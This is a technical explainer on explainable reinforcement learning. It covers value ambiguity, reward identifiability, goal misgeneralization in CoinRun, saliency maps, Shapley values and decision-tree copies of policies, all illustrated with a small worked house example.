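# Explaining reinforcement learning agents: policies, value functions and learned world models

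## What do a policy, a value function and a world model each store?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to make a sequence of decisions. At each step the agent takes an action, its environment moves to a new situation, and the agent receives a number called the reward. Over many attempts, the learning algorithm adjusts the agent to make behaviour that has led to a lot of reward more likely, without being given the right answers. AlphaGo, the first AI system to beat a human grandmaster at the board game Go, learned partly in this way. So did a robot hand that OpenAI trained to manipulate a Rubik's cube, whose controller needed 100 years of simulated data, according to Kevin Murphy's book-length overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

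Very little of that century of training survives as a record. What remains is usually one or more neural networks that turn a description of the current situation into an action. Explainable reinforcement learning is the field that tries to explain to people why such an agent acts as it does. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers and finds no agreement on how to sort them. How much any of these methods can explain depends on what the agent has kept from its training, which may be only a rule for acting, or may also include estimates of future reward or a model of how its surroundings work.

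### States, rewards and the return

A state s describes the agent's situation, and an action a is a move available to it there. The reward function R(s,a) gives the number the agent receives for taking action a in state s. The transition function P(s′|s,a) gives the probability that the next state is s′ after the agent takes action a in state s. Together these make up a Markov decision process, where "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Many real agents see only part of the state. A robot in a maze may face a door that looks like several others, so it needs some memory of what it saw earlier to know where it is.

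The agent's objective is the return, the sum of all rewards from now on, with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. In Murphy's example, the final reward is 1 and γ = 0.99. The reward contributes 0.86 if the agent reaches it in 15 steps and 0.84 if it takes 17, so the shorter route has a slightly higher value. At γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts. We can also interpret 1 − γ as the probability that the interaction ends at the next step.

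A small house makes this concrete. From the hall S, the left door opens into room L and the right door into room R. Room L has two further doors, one to a pantry P with a reward of 10 and one to a closet C with a reward of 0. Room R has a single door, to an office O with a reward of 6. The hall, L and R pay nothing. The agent stands in S at time 0, moves one room per step, and collects a room's reward during the step it spends there. The episode ends after P, C or O. With γ = 0.9, the two routes worth considering have these returns:

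- left, then the pantry: 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 10 = 8.1
- right, then the office: 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 6 = 4.86

Some examples, including a grid world in Murphy's overview, give the reward on entering a state. Doing that here would remove one factor of 0.9 without changing the ranking. Discounting doesn't affect the ranking here because both rewards are two steps away. If there were five extra rooms on the way to the pantry, discounting would reduce the value of the left route to 4.78, just below that of the route to the office.

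### Policies and values

A policy, written π, is the rule that gives the agent's action, or the probability of each action, in every state. In most modern agents it is a neural network. A value function is an estimate of the return, and it comes in two versions. V(s) is the expected return from state s onwards if the agent follows its policy. Q(s,a) is the expected return if the agent first takes action a, whatever its policy would have picked, and follows the policy after that. In symbols:

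V(s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | start in s, follow π ]

Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′), where the sum runs over the possible next states s′

In the house every move has a certain outcome, so the sum has a single term: Q(S,left) = 0 + 0.9 × V(L). But V(L) depends on which door the agent takes once it is in L. An agent that always picks the pantry has V(L) = 0.9 × 10 = 9, and so Q(S,left) = 8.1. An agent that tosses a coin between pantry and closet has V(L) = 4.5, and so Q(S,left) = 4.05. For the coin-tossing agent the right-hand door, at 4.86, is the better move, although the house is exactly the same. A value is always a value under some policy. Unless a policy is specified, the house's values are those of the best one, which satisfy

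V(s) = max over a of [ R(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′) ]

and the best action in any state is simply the one with the highest Q.

### Learning a value from one step at a time

The equation above needs P and R, and an agent that has just arrived in the house has neither. Temporal-difference learning gets around this by correcting each estimate towards what the next step turns up. After a move from s to s′ with reward r, the agent computes an error δ and shifts its estimate by a fraction α of it, the learning rate:

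δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

Suppose an agent that has learned V(P) = 10 but still has V(L) = 0 walks from L into P. The step in L gives no reward, so δ = 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9, and with α = 0.2 the estimate V(L) rises from 0 to 1.8. The next time the agent walks from S to L, V(S) moves a fifth of the way towards 0.9 × 1.8 = 1.62. If the agent keeps taking this route, V(L) settles at 9 and V(S) at 8.1. The pantry's value spreads back one room at a time, and the only information about L used in the hall's update is the value currently stored for L.

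Q-learning, a widely used algorithm, applies the same correction to Q(s,a), but uses the highest Q-value available in the next state in place of V(s′). With a table of values, temporal-difference learning converges to the right answer under suitable conditions. Murphy notes that it can diverge when a neural network replaces the table, which is one reason not to treat a deep network's value estimates as exact.

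Algorithms differ in which of these they store. Q-learning stores only Q, and its implicit policy is to pick the action with the highest Q-value. REINFORCE, an older method that adjusts the policy directly, stores no value function, so the agent has no stored estimate of how well it is likely to do. Actor-critic methods train a policy (the actor) together with a value network (the critic), which serves mainly to make the policy's training less noisy.

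### Model-free and model-based agents

All the agents so far are model-free, meaning they learn a policy or values from experience without an explicit model of how the environment changes. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* (Russek, Momennejad and colleagues, 2017) discusses how brains might do this. It describes temporal-difference learning as updating a cached value, an estimate of long-run reward that the agent looks up when it has to choose instead of recalculating it.

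A model-based agent learns P(s′|s,a), the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and R(s,a), the reward for taking that action in that state. It then computes values or actions from them. A world model is a learned predictor of what follows from a state and an action. Usage varies a little on whether it includes rewards. Murphy sometimes uses the term for the transitions alone and sometimes for both.

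Looking up a cached value takes almost no computation. Computing one can take a lot, since a full search through |S| states and |A| actions to a depth of d steps takes time on the order of (|S| × |A|)^d. But the model-based agent has the individual steps that make up the value. *Humans rationally balance detailed and temporally abstract world models*, another study from the psychology of planning, describes the same tradeoff, in which model-free learning avoids the search but its stored values can become wrong when distant goals or connections change.

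Here is the house as each kind of agent would store it.

| What the agent keeps | Its entries for the house |
|---|---|
| Policy | S: left. L: pantry door. R: office door. |
| State values V | S 8.1, L 9, R 5.4, P 10, C 0, O 6 |
| Action values Q | S-left 8.1, S-right 4.86, L-pantry 9, L-closet 0, R-office 5.4 |
| World model, transitions | S-left → L, S-right → R, L-pantry → P, L-closet → C, R-office → O |
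| World model, rewards | P 10, O 6, all other rooms 0 |

The policy has three entries, none of which is a number. The entry "S: left" doesn't show how much better left is than right, or that there is a pantry. The state values rank the rooms, but they aren't enough to choose a door, because V(L) = 9 helps only if the agent also has the information that left leads to L. Q-values solve that problem by attaching the number to the action, but an entry such as 8.1 doesn't record which room the action leads to.

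A world model predicts next states and rewards but doesn't store which actions are better, so an agent that had only a world model would have to compute what to do. The optimal policy and value function can both be computed from the model once the discount factor γ is fixed. An agent can also store other quantities, such as the successor representation, which is the expected discounted number of future visits to each state.

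A real agent has no such table to print out, because a network computes its policy and values from inputs such as camera images. Its world model, if it has one, may predict the next internal code rather than a named room. The house example is useful because every entry is visible, so we can check what an explanation gets right.

### Four questions about one decision

Suppose the agent in the hall goes left and someone asks why. That could be a request for several different things.

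They may want to know which inputs the action depended on. If the agent sees the hall through a camera, its input is a picture of two doors, some floor and perhaps a lamp. One could answer by identifying the part of the picture that mattered, without mentioning the pantry.

People may also want to know what outcome the agent expected. One answer is "a return of 8.1". For most people, "the pantry, two steps from now" is a better answer, but only some agents store the information needed to produce it.

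People often want to know why an agent took one action and not another. An adequate answer has to compare the two, whether by their values (8.1 against 4.86) or by where they lead (the pantry against the office). *Explainability in reinforcement learning* (2022) describes a method that treats the learned policy as the "fact" and the user's preferred policy as the "foil", simulates both, and compares their consequences. In the house, one simulation ends in the pantry with a reward of 10 and the other in the office with a reward of 6. This answers the question well, but it requires a way to simulate the environment, which a policy alone doesn't provide. The same paper reports a study in which people tended to prefer explanations of a whole policy to explanations of a single action, so comparing entire routes may suit them.

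Finally, someone may ask which experience led to the decision. In the house, that would be the training runs in which the agent opened the pantry door. An agent that had only tried the closet would have V(L) = 0 and would go right. The table above doesn't record which runs took place.

Published taxonomies partly overlap with the four questions. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which shares its main title with Saulières's survey, has separate categories for the features that affect an action, the past experiences or parts of the decision process that led to the current behaviour, and summaries of long-term behaviour. Saulières instead sorts methods by whether they explain the policy, a particular sequence of interactions, or a particular action. The four questions are more useful for judging whether an explanation succeeds, because a method can explain an action well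 without answering the question that was asked about it.

### Readable, convincing and faithful explanations

Designers can explain an agent in two broad ways. They can make the policy interpretable from the start, for example by having the agent learn a decision tree or a short set of rules that a person can read. Or they can train whatever works best and then produce a post-hoc explanation. Saulières lists 54 works that learn a readable policy directly and 34 that train a surrogate, a simpler model that copies an opaque policy. The count of 54 is generous because it includes 20 works that learn hierarchical policies, which split a task into subtasks, and only 12 of those 20 focus on interpretability.

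Even a readable policy doesn't explain the agent's choices. "In the hall, go left" is about as interpretable as a policy can be, but it doesn't include a reason for going left.

The bigger worry with post-hoc explanations is whether they are true. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), a paper on language processing, Jacovi and Goldberg separate plausibility, how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning. Their example is a system with an extra component that learns from human-written explanations to produce text about the model's decisions. That text may be very persuasive, but nothing ensures that it reflects how the model decided. They add that when a judge relies on an explanation of a model's prediction that someone will reoffend, the worst case may be an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful.

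The same thing can happen in the house if a lamp hung over the left door in every training run and the trained network heads for the lamp. "It went left because the pantry is worth more than the office" sounds right and agrees with every number in the table, but it is false as an account of what produced the action. For an agent that does choose by comparing two entries in a Q-table, "8.1 is more than 4.86" is completely faithful, but most people would find it a poor explanation.

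Nobody can tell what a large network stores just by inspecting it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that researchers assess faithfulness, or how accurately an explanation reflects a model's workings, through proxies that rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of it. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) repeats an older warning that post-hoc explanations can end up optimised for plausibility, and favours testing faithfulness through systematic intervention rather than people's impressions. Both papers concern language models, but the same difficulty applies to any network whose workings are hard to read.

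This research often uses two tools for looking inside a network. One is a linear probe, a linear classifier or regression that researchers train to read some quantity, such as the distance to the pantry, from the network's internal activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the network may not use it.

An intervention is a deliberate change to an input or an internal activation, made to test its effect on behaviour. If an experimenter moves the lamp to the right-hand door and the agent then walks right, the explanation based on the pantry is at best incomplete.

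## Why can reasons not be read back from a trained policy or value?

Suppose the office in the house now gives a reward of 10, the same as the pantry. Going left and going right from the hall are then both worth 0.81 × 10 = 8.1, so a stored value of 8.1 for the hall doesn't show which room the agent is heading for.

The 8.1 is a total, and many different futures have the same total. It is also an average over chance, so a room that always gives a reward of 10 has the same value as one that gives 20 half the time and nothing otherwise. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2024) gives an example where the totals are close but the futures are very different. A drone can fly up to a treasure chest worth 4 points, or down past four coins worth 1 point each. With γ = 0.95, going up has a Q-value of 3.26 and going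 down has 3.52. The discounted rewards at each step are 0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86 and 0.81 for going down, and four zeros and then 3.26 for going up. Each list adds up to its Q-value, but the list can't be recovered from the Q-value. The drone goes down only because the coins come sooner, which can't be seen from the two Q-values.

A policy contains only the preferred actions, not the totals. With the office reward back at 6, the entry "S: left" would be the same whether the pantry reward was 6.01 or 1,000. If both rewards are 10, the agent has to break the tie, and an arbitrary "left" looks the same as a "left" that reflects a real difference. A policy that gives probabilities can keep a little more information. If the agent picks each action with probability proportional to exp(Q), it goes left 96% of the time when the office reward is 6 and 52% when it is 9.9. Those probabilities reveal how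 much the totals for the two doors differ, but not what is behind the doors.

Training also averages over episodes. We can rewrite the temporal-difference update as

V(s) ← (1 − α)V(s) + α[r + γV(s′)]

so each new experience gets a weight of α, and the weight of everything before it shrinks by a factor of 1 − α. With α = 0.2, the weight of a single experience falls from 0.2 to about 0.02 after ten more updates of the same entry. The entry has no separate record of it. In a neural network the mixing goes further, since an update for one state changes weights that the network also uses for others. Tracing a decision to particular episodes therefore takes more than the trained agent.

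### Value ambiguity

Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, proved an impossibility result from the problem with totals. They wanted explanations that give the future states an agent expects to reach by taking an action. They proved (Theorem 1) that if a Markov decision process has more than one optimal policy, no method can produce such an explanation after training. They call the cause value ambiguity.

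Their example has a start state s₀ with two actions, up to s₁ or down to s₂, neither of which gives a reward. From s₁, going up again gives a reward of 2 and going down gives 1. From s₂, going down again gives 2 and going up gives 1. There is no discounting or randomness. The highest possible return from s₀ is 2, which the agent can get by going up twice or down twice.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose some method could take the value V(s₀) = 2 and return the route the agent expects to follow. Two Q-learning agents that break the tie differently would both have this value but go opposite ways. Given the same input, the method must return the same route for both agents, so it would be wrong about one of them. Yau and colleagues point out that this also rules out training a second model to predict an agent's future from the behaviour of earlier agents with similar Q-values. The problem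 gets worse in longer chains because more states can share a value.

I think the proof is sound, but it is narrower than the abstract's claim that general methods for post-hoc explanations of this kind are impossible.

 

The ambiguity in the house depends partly on the tie. If the office were worth 6, there would be only one optimal policy, and someone with the floor plan and the list of rewards could work out that the 8.1 comes from the pantry. Exact ties do occur in practice, because a grid of streets often has several equally short routes. Yau and colleagues found one in a simulated taxi task, where the best and second-best actions led along different but equally good routes. Without the floor plan, removing the tie doesn't help much, because a room worth 9 one step away would also give the hall a value of 8.1.

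The proof also starts from a single number. Someone with the whole Q-table and a map of the transitions could follow the highest Q-value from s₁ and from s₂ to see where each first move leads. This would show what changes if the agent goes up instead of down. Yau and colleagues consider that question impossible to answer, and it is impossible to answer from the Q-values alone.

### Running the agent forward

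An engineer usually has the policy and often a simulator. With both, they can let the agent act and watch where it goes, which is called a rollout. In the house, one rollout is enough, but if chance affects what happens, the engineer needs many.

A rollout shows what will happen, though, which can differ from what the agent learned to expect. Suppose someone empties the pantry after training. The rollout now shows the agent walking to a room with no reward. Its stored value for going left is still 8.1, and the correct explanation of its choice involves the reward of 10 it learned to expect, which it won't get.

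Yau and colleagues show this with two agents that play simplified blackjack, one well trained and one that learned from a small, fixed replay buffer, a store of past moves that the learning algorithm reuses. Both agents hold cards totalling 7 while the dealer shows a 5. For each agent, the researchers compared rollouts with a belief map, a table of expected future states built alongside the Q-values during training. The poorly trained agent stopped taking cards early, and its map gave more weight to going bust after taking a card.

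No single card can take a hand from 7 past 21, so the busts the agent expects must come from later draws. A rollout deals from the real deck, and an agent that stops early will rarely go bust in one. Someone watching would see overcautious play but not the expectation that produced it. If the few stored hands happened to include many busts, the belief map would reflect that, but the rollout wouldn't.

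The mismatch can also go the other way, with a rollout making the future look much more certain than it was for the agent. In cartpole, a task where the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright, the simulator is deterministic and repeats the same run from the same start. The agent gets only a coarse version of the positions and speeds, which Yau and colleagues think is why its belief map spreads over many possible futures.

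### One policy fits many goals

Even a perfect rollout does not establish the agent's goal. It may show the agent passing through room L on the way to the pantry, but the goal could be to reach either room. Inverse reinforcement learning attempts to infer a reward function from behaviour. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) characterised all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal, and identified the size of that set as a key difficulty, which they called degeneracy.

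Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, derives their condition. If the reward depends only on the current state, it is the same whichever action the agent takes, so it drops out of the comparison between actions. A policy is then optimal exactly when its action leads to next states with at least as high an expected value as any other action would:

Σ P(s′|s,π(s)) V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′), for every state s and action a

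In the house, this means that V(L) ≥ V(R) and V(P) ≥ V(C). All the reward functions below meet both conditions, so the policy "left, then the pantry" is optimal for every one.

| Rewards (all other rooms 0) | V(L) | V(R) | Why left is a best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| P 10, O 6 | 9 | 5.4 | The pantry pays more than the office |
| L 5, P 1 | 5.9 | 0 | Room L pays well by itself |
| P 1, O −10 | 0.9 | −9 | The office carries a penalty |
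| None | 0 | 0 | Every action is equally good |

Ng and Russell suggest heuristics for picking the reward function that best separates the observed policy from the alternatives. These produce a single answer, but the choice depends on the heuristic, because the observed behaviour fits the other candidate reward functions just as well.

How much of the reward one can recover depends on what the agent kept. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked this out for an idealised case with finitely many states, known transitions and a known discount factor. A complete Q-table turns out to preserve a lot. Rearranging the equation for Q gives

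R(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′)

so for the step from L to the pantry the reward is 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0, as it should be. If the reward can also depend on which next state comes up, the Q-values fix only its average over the possible next states. This doesn't conflict with value ambiguity. In the two-route example, the full table and the map would reveal both rewards of 2, and the agent's way of breaking the tie would still be unknown.

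A Boltzmann-rational policy, which picks each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ) for some fixed β, preserves less. Its probabilities depend only on the gaps between Q-values in each state. One can therefore add a bonus for entering a state and take it back when the agent leaves, a change known as potential shaping:

R′(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here Φ is any function of the state that is zero where the episode ends. Setting Φ(L) = 5 adds 4.5 to the agent's reward for entering L and subtracts 5 for leaving. From the hall, the subtraction is one step away, so it is discounted to 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. The two changes cancel and the behaviour stays the same. A policy that only marks the best actions preserves the least information and is consistent with every row of the table above.

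These results assume unlimited data and an agent whose choices match the theory exactly. Skalse and colleagues note that real demonstrations rarely fit these assumptions perfectly.

Some of this ambiguity is harmless. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that any reward function with the same optimal policies will do if the aim is to compute an optimal policy. But the ambiguity matters to someone who asks why the agent went left, because the rows of the table imply different answers.

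Behaviour in more than one setting can narrow down the possible rewards. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, studied agents whose objective includes a bonus for keeping their actions random. They proved that behaviour under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, is enough to recover the reward up to a constant. In the house, if the pantry were bricked up, an agent with the rewards in the first row should switch to the office, while one with the rewards in the second row should still go left. But this works only if the agent learns a new policy for the altered house, because the old policy has "S: left" under either set of rewards.

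### The coin at the end of the level

Testing a trained agent in a changed environment, without retraining it, can show which of the goals that fitted its training also fit its behaviour elsewhere. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, did this with CoinRun, a platform game with automatically generated levels. The agent starts on the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is the only source of reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. For the test, the researchers put the coin in random places that the agent could reach.

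The agents still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, but they generally ignored the coin. The reward function was correct, but on every training level, going to the right-hand end earned the same reward as going to the coin, so nothing in the rewards favoured one over the other.

Counting collected coins can be misleading because an agent running to the right will hit some of them by accident. Langosco and colleagues estimated how often an agent that couldn't see the coin would collect it, and their trained agents collected it somewhat more often than that. A follow-up paper, *CoinRun* (2023), reports that a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, against 55.50% for a baseline agent. It suggests that the small difference may just come from the trained agent being better at avoiding monsters, lava and getting stuck. Without the baseline, the 59% result would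 seem to show that the agent pursues the coin but often fails to get it.

More varied training helps, but the amount of variety needed seems to depend on the task. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found a large improvement when only 2% of training levels had a randomly placed coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original failure and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for agents to find them anywhere. But in a maze where the agent had learned to find cheese in the top right corner, Langosco and colleagues had to spread the cheese over quite a large area before the agent stopped relying on the location.

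Inferring the policy's goal from the critic would have given the wrong answer for this agent. The critic's value estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and highest when the agent was touching the end wall. The presence of a coin made no discernible difference. Langosco and colleagues then made the wall passable. An agent that was trying to reach the wall should have stopped there, but this one kept moving right and went through in all 114 cases. The critic is best described as "get to the wall" and the policy as "move right", although both were parts of the same agent and learned from the same rewards.

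### Policy compression in information theory

It is natural to call all these losses compression, since a long history of training ends up as a few numbers or a network. "Policy compression" also has a narrower meaning, which has nothing to do with summarising experience. Lai and Gershman (2024), in *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression*, use it for making a policy depend less on the state. They measure that dependence, which they call policy complexity, by the mutual information between states and actions. *Action subsampling supports policy compression in large action spaces* gives the formula:

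I(S;A) = Σ P(s) Σ π(a|s) log [ π(a|s) / P(a) ]

The outer sum runs over states and the inner one over actions. P(s) is how often each state comes up, and P(a) is how often the agent takes action a overall. With logarithms to base 2, the result is in bits.

Lai and Gershman use an example with three states and three actions, where action 1 is right in two of the states and action 2 is right in the third. Suppose the states are equally common and the agent always acts correctly. Then P(action 1) = 2/3 and P(action 2) = 1/3, and the mutual information is

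2/3 × log₂(1 ÷ 2/3) + 1/3 × log₂(1 ÷ 1/3) = 0.39 + 0.53 = 0.92 bits

If each state had its own correct action, the figure would be log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits. An agent that always took action 1 would need 0 bits because it could ignore the state, and it would still be right two times out of three.

An agent with a limit somewhere between 0 and 0.92 bits has to give up some reward. The best policy under such a limit is

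π(a|s) ∝ P(a) × exp(βQ(s,a))

where a tighter limit means a smaller β. The factor P(a) pulls the agent towards actions it takes often, so its mistakes in the third state lean towards action 1. Nothing about the third state explains such a mistake. The explanation is that action 1 is usually right elsewhere. Lai and Gershman found this bias in an online experiment with 200 people, who had to learn which of three keys to press for each picture. Time pressure made their choices depend even less on the picture.

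A policy learned from 100 years of simulated data has the same mutual information as an identical policy typed in by hand, if both meet the same states equally often. The same is true of the policies for all four sets of rewards in the table above, when each is "left, then the pantry". Mutual information measures how strongly the action depends on the state, but doesn't identify which parts of the state matter.

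## What do input attributions and simplified copies of a policy show?

To find out which parts of the state matter, researchers alter or hide parts of the input and measure how the output changes. This gives an attribution, a score for each pixel or feature. They also replace the whole policy with something small enough to read, such as a decision tree or a graph. None of the methods in this section traces a decision back to particular training episodes.

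### Saliency maps

A saliency map is an overlay on the agent's input that is brightest where a change would affect the output most. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, made such maps for actor-critic agents that played Atari video games from the screen image. Their method has four steps for each frame:

1. Pick a point on the screen and blur a small area around it. In Pong, blurring the ball makes its exact position uncertain.
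2. Feed the blurred frame to the network, leaving all earlier frames as they were.
3. Compare the network's outputs with and without the blur. For the policy, these are the logits u, the raw scores for each action before the network turns them into probabilities. The saliency of the point is S = ½ Σ (u − u′)², where u′ is the score after blurring and the sum runs over actions.
4. Repeat for points five pixels apart and colour the results over the frame, in blue for the policy. Doing the same with the critic's value gives a second map, in red.

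Suppose the agent in the hall scores the left door 2 and the right door 1, and blurring the lamp changes these scores to 1.2 and 1.6. The agent now prefers the right door, and the lamp's saliency is ½ × (0.64 + 0.36) = 0.5. If the blur had instead raised both scores by 1, the saliency would be 1, but the action probabilities would stay the same because they depend only on the difference between the scores. So a region can be bright even when the action doesn't depend on it.

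The Pong agent beat the game's built-in opponent over 95% of the time, often with a shot the opponent couldn't return. Greydanus and colleagues watched it play and thought it was luring the opponent to the bottom of the screen, then aiming for the top. But until after the shot, the saliency map was bright almost only around the agent's own paddle, and not around the ball. They concluded that the agent had learned a precise series of moves that works because the game is deterministic, and had overfitted to this one opponent.

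That may be right, but the map is weak evidence for it. The blur affects only the current frame, and the network's memory can still hold the ball's earlier positions. Playing the agent against an opponent that moves differently would be a more direct test.

Saliency maps are more convincing when researchers know what shortcut to look for. Greydanus and colleagues added "hint pixels" at the top of the screen to encode an expert agent's most probable action, so a new agent could learn to use the hints without learning the game. They report that saliency maps helped non-experts detect agents that were earning high rewards for the wrong reasons.

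### Changing the game instead of the picture

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. Strong agents often dig a tunnel through the wall so that the ball bounces around behind it. Saliency maps of these agents can be bright at the tunnel, which suggests that they have learned to aim at tunnels.

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, tested this by moving the tunnel. They used a version of the game that let them edit the positions of objects and redraw the screen. The result was an ordinary frame, unlike a blurred image, which the game would never show. If the agent had learned to aim at tunnels in general, the bright patch should have moved with the tunnel. It didn't, whether they mirrored the bricks alone or the bricks, ball and paddle together.

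An agent that always digs on one side might respond to gaps there and nowhere else, so the original map could still be accurate for that frame. But one bright patch isn't enough to support a general claim about tunnels.

Atrey and colleagues also reviewed how other researchers had used saliency maps. They found 46 claims in 11 papers. All 46 treated bright regions as what the agent was focusing on, and 40 also proposed an explanation of its behaviour. Only 3 came with further evidence. Some would be hard to test, such as the claim that an agent shot at a diver because it "misunderstood" the diver as an enemy. Atrey and colleagues recommend using the maps to form hypotheses and then testing them by changing the game.

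### Shapley values

Hiding one input at a time can miss redundant inputs. Suppose an agent goes left whenever a lamp or a food sign hangs over the left door. If both are there, hiding either one doesn't change the agent's choice, so both get an importance score of zero.

Shapley values, which come from a 1953 method for dividing a payoff among players, avoid this by hiding features in every combination. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) applies them to the features of an agent's state. All the features start hidden and are revealed one by one. A feature's Shapley value is the change in output when it is revealed, averaged over every possible order.

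Suppose the agent's probability of going left depends on the lamp and the sign like this:

| | Sign on the left | Sign on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Lamp on the left | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Lamp on the right | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The four cases are equally common, and today both objects are on the left. With both features hidden, the probability is the average of all four cells, 0.5. With only the lamp known it is the average of the top row, 0.8, and with only the sign known it is the average of the left column, 0.6. There are two orders:

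- lamp, then sign: the lamp adds 0.3 and the sign adds 0.2
- sign, then lamp: the sign adds 0.1 and the lamp adds 0.4

The lamp's Shapley value is therefore 0.35 and the sign's is 0.15. They add up to 0.5, the difference between the probability with everything known and with nothing known. For n features, the general formula is

φᵢ = Σ [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(C with i) − v(C) ]

where C runs over all sets of features that leave out i, and v(C) is the output when only the features in C are known. An agent with 16 features has 2¹⁶ = 65,536 such sets to evaluate, so large problems need approximations.

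Shapley proved that this is the only way to divide the credit that satisfies four conditions. The scores must add up to the total change, two features with identical effects must get the same score, and a feature that never changes the output must get zero. When two games are added together, each feature's score in the combined game must be the sum of its scores in the separate games.

The proof covers how to divide the credit once v is fixed, but v can be defined in more than one way. Suppose the lamp and the sign always hung over the same door during training. If we fill in hidden features using only states that occur, one object's position reveals the other's, so both get a score of 0.2, and the sign gets half the credit even if the network ignores it.

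The alternative is to fill in hidden features without regard to the known ones. This gives a score of zero to a sign that the network ignores, but it relies on outputs for combinations the network has never received as input, such as a lamp on the left and a sign on the right. Beechey and colleagues describe both approaches as common.

### Behaviour, outcomes and predictions

Beechey and colleagues argue that earlier work often left unclear what the Shapley values were explaining. They separate an agent's behaviour (which action it takes), its outcomes (the reward it collects) and its predictions (its estimates of those outcomes, such as the value function V). A feature can matter a lot for one of these and not at all for another.

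To see how, suppose the pantry and the office always give the same reward as each other, 10 on good days and 4 on bad days. A note in the hall shows which kind of day it is, and the agent always takes the door with the lamp over it. Good and bad days are equally common, and so are the two lamp positions. Today is a good day and the lamp is on the left.

| What is being explained | Nothing known | Only lamp known | Only note known | Both known | Lamp's score | Note's score |
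|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour: probability of going left | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Prediction: V(S) | 5.67 | 5.67 | 8.1 | 8.1 | 0 | 2.43 |
| Outcome: return collected today | 8.1 | 8.1 | 8.1 | 8.1 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, the agent has to act without the hidden features. If it can't see the lamp, it picks a door at random, but it gets 8.1 either way. Someone who used the prediction scores to explain the action would conclude that the note made the agent go left, but the agent would have gone left on a bad day too.

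The behaviour scores show which inputs the action depended on, which the policy's saliency map is also meant to show. The other two rows show which inputs a number depends on, but not that the number comes from a pantry.

### Copying a policy into a decision tree

Saliency maps and the Shapley values above explain one state at a time, while a surrogate describes the whole policy. Half of the surrogate works that Saulières lists in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* use decision trees, which apply a series of yes-or-no tests to the state to reach an action. The simplest way to build such a tree is to record the states the trained policy visits and the actions it takes there, then fit the tree to that data.

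The copy's mistakes change which states come next. In LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft has to land softly between two flags. If the copy fires an engine late, the craft may tilt to an angle it never reached under the original policy, and the recording has no examples of what to do there. Even a copy that picks the right action 98% of the time has a 13% chance of getting through 100 steps without a mistake (0.98¹⁰⁰).

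The usual remedy is to run the copy, record what the original policy would have done in each state the copy reaches, add these examples to the data and refit the tree. VIPER (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) produces decision trees this way, and gives more weight to states where a wrong action would lose a lot of reward.

In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) used the simpler method. They ran each trained policy for 1,000 episodes and fitted copies to the states it visited. They compared decision trees with logistic regression and linear regression. Logistic regression computes a weighted sum of the features for each action and predicts the action with the highest sum. Linear regression computes a single weighted sum and rounds it to the nearest action number.

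They measured agreement, the percentage of states in which the copy and the original choose the same action, and the copy's return as a percentage of the original's. These are the returns for LunarLander, where PPO, A2C and DQN are three algorithms that trained the original policies:

| Original policy | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 81.8% | 99.1% | −258.1% |
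| A2C | 55.0% | 44.9% | −598.8% |
| DQN | 45.6% | 198.4% | −1,471.0% |

Linear regression does badly because the action numbers are arbitrary. In LunarLander, 0 means do nothing, 1 fires the left engine and 2 fires the main engine, so the regression predicts "fire the left engine" for a state halfway between "do nothing" and "fire the main engine".

Decision trees did much better on two Atari games. In Ms. Pac-Man they matched the returns of the PPO and DQN policies almost exactly, and in Road Runner they reached 102.7% and 98.9% of those policies' returns. The A2C policies in these games repeated a single action throughout, so copying them is trivial.

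A simplified copy can agree with the original policy more often than another copy does and still earn a lower return. For the DQN policy in LunarLander, the tree agreed with the original in 78.0% of states and logistic regression in 73.0%, but logistic regression earned over four times the return. Agreement weights every state equally, although a wrong action just above the ground can matter far more than one high up.

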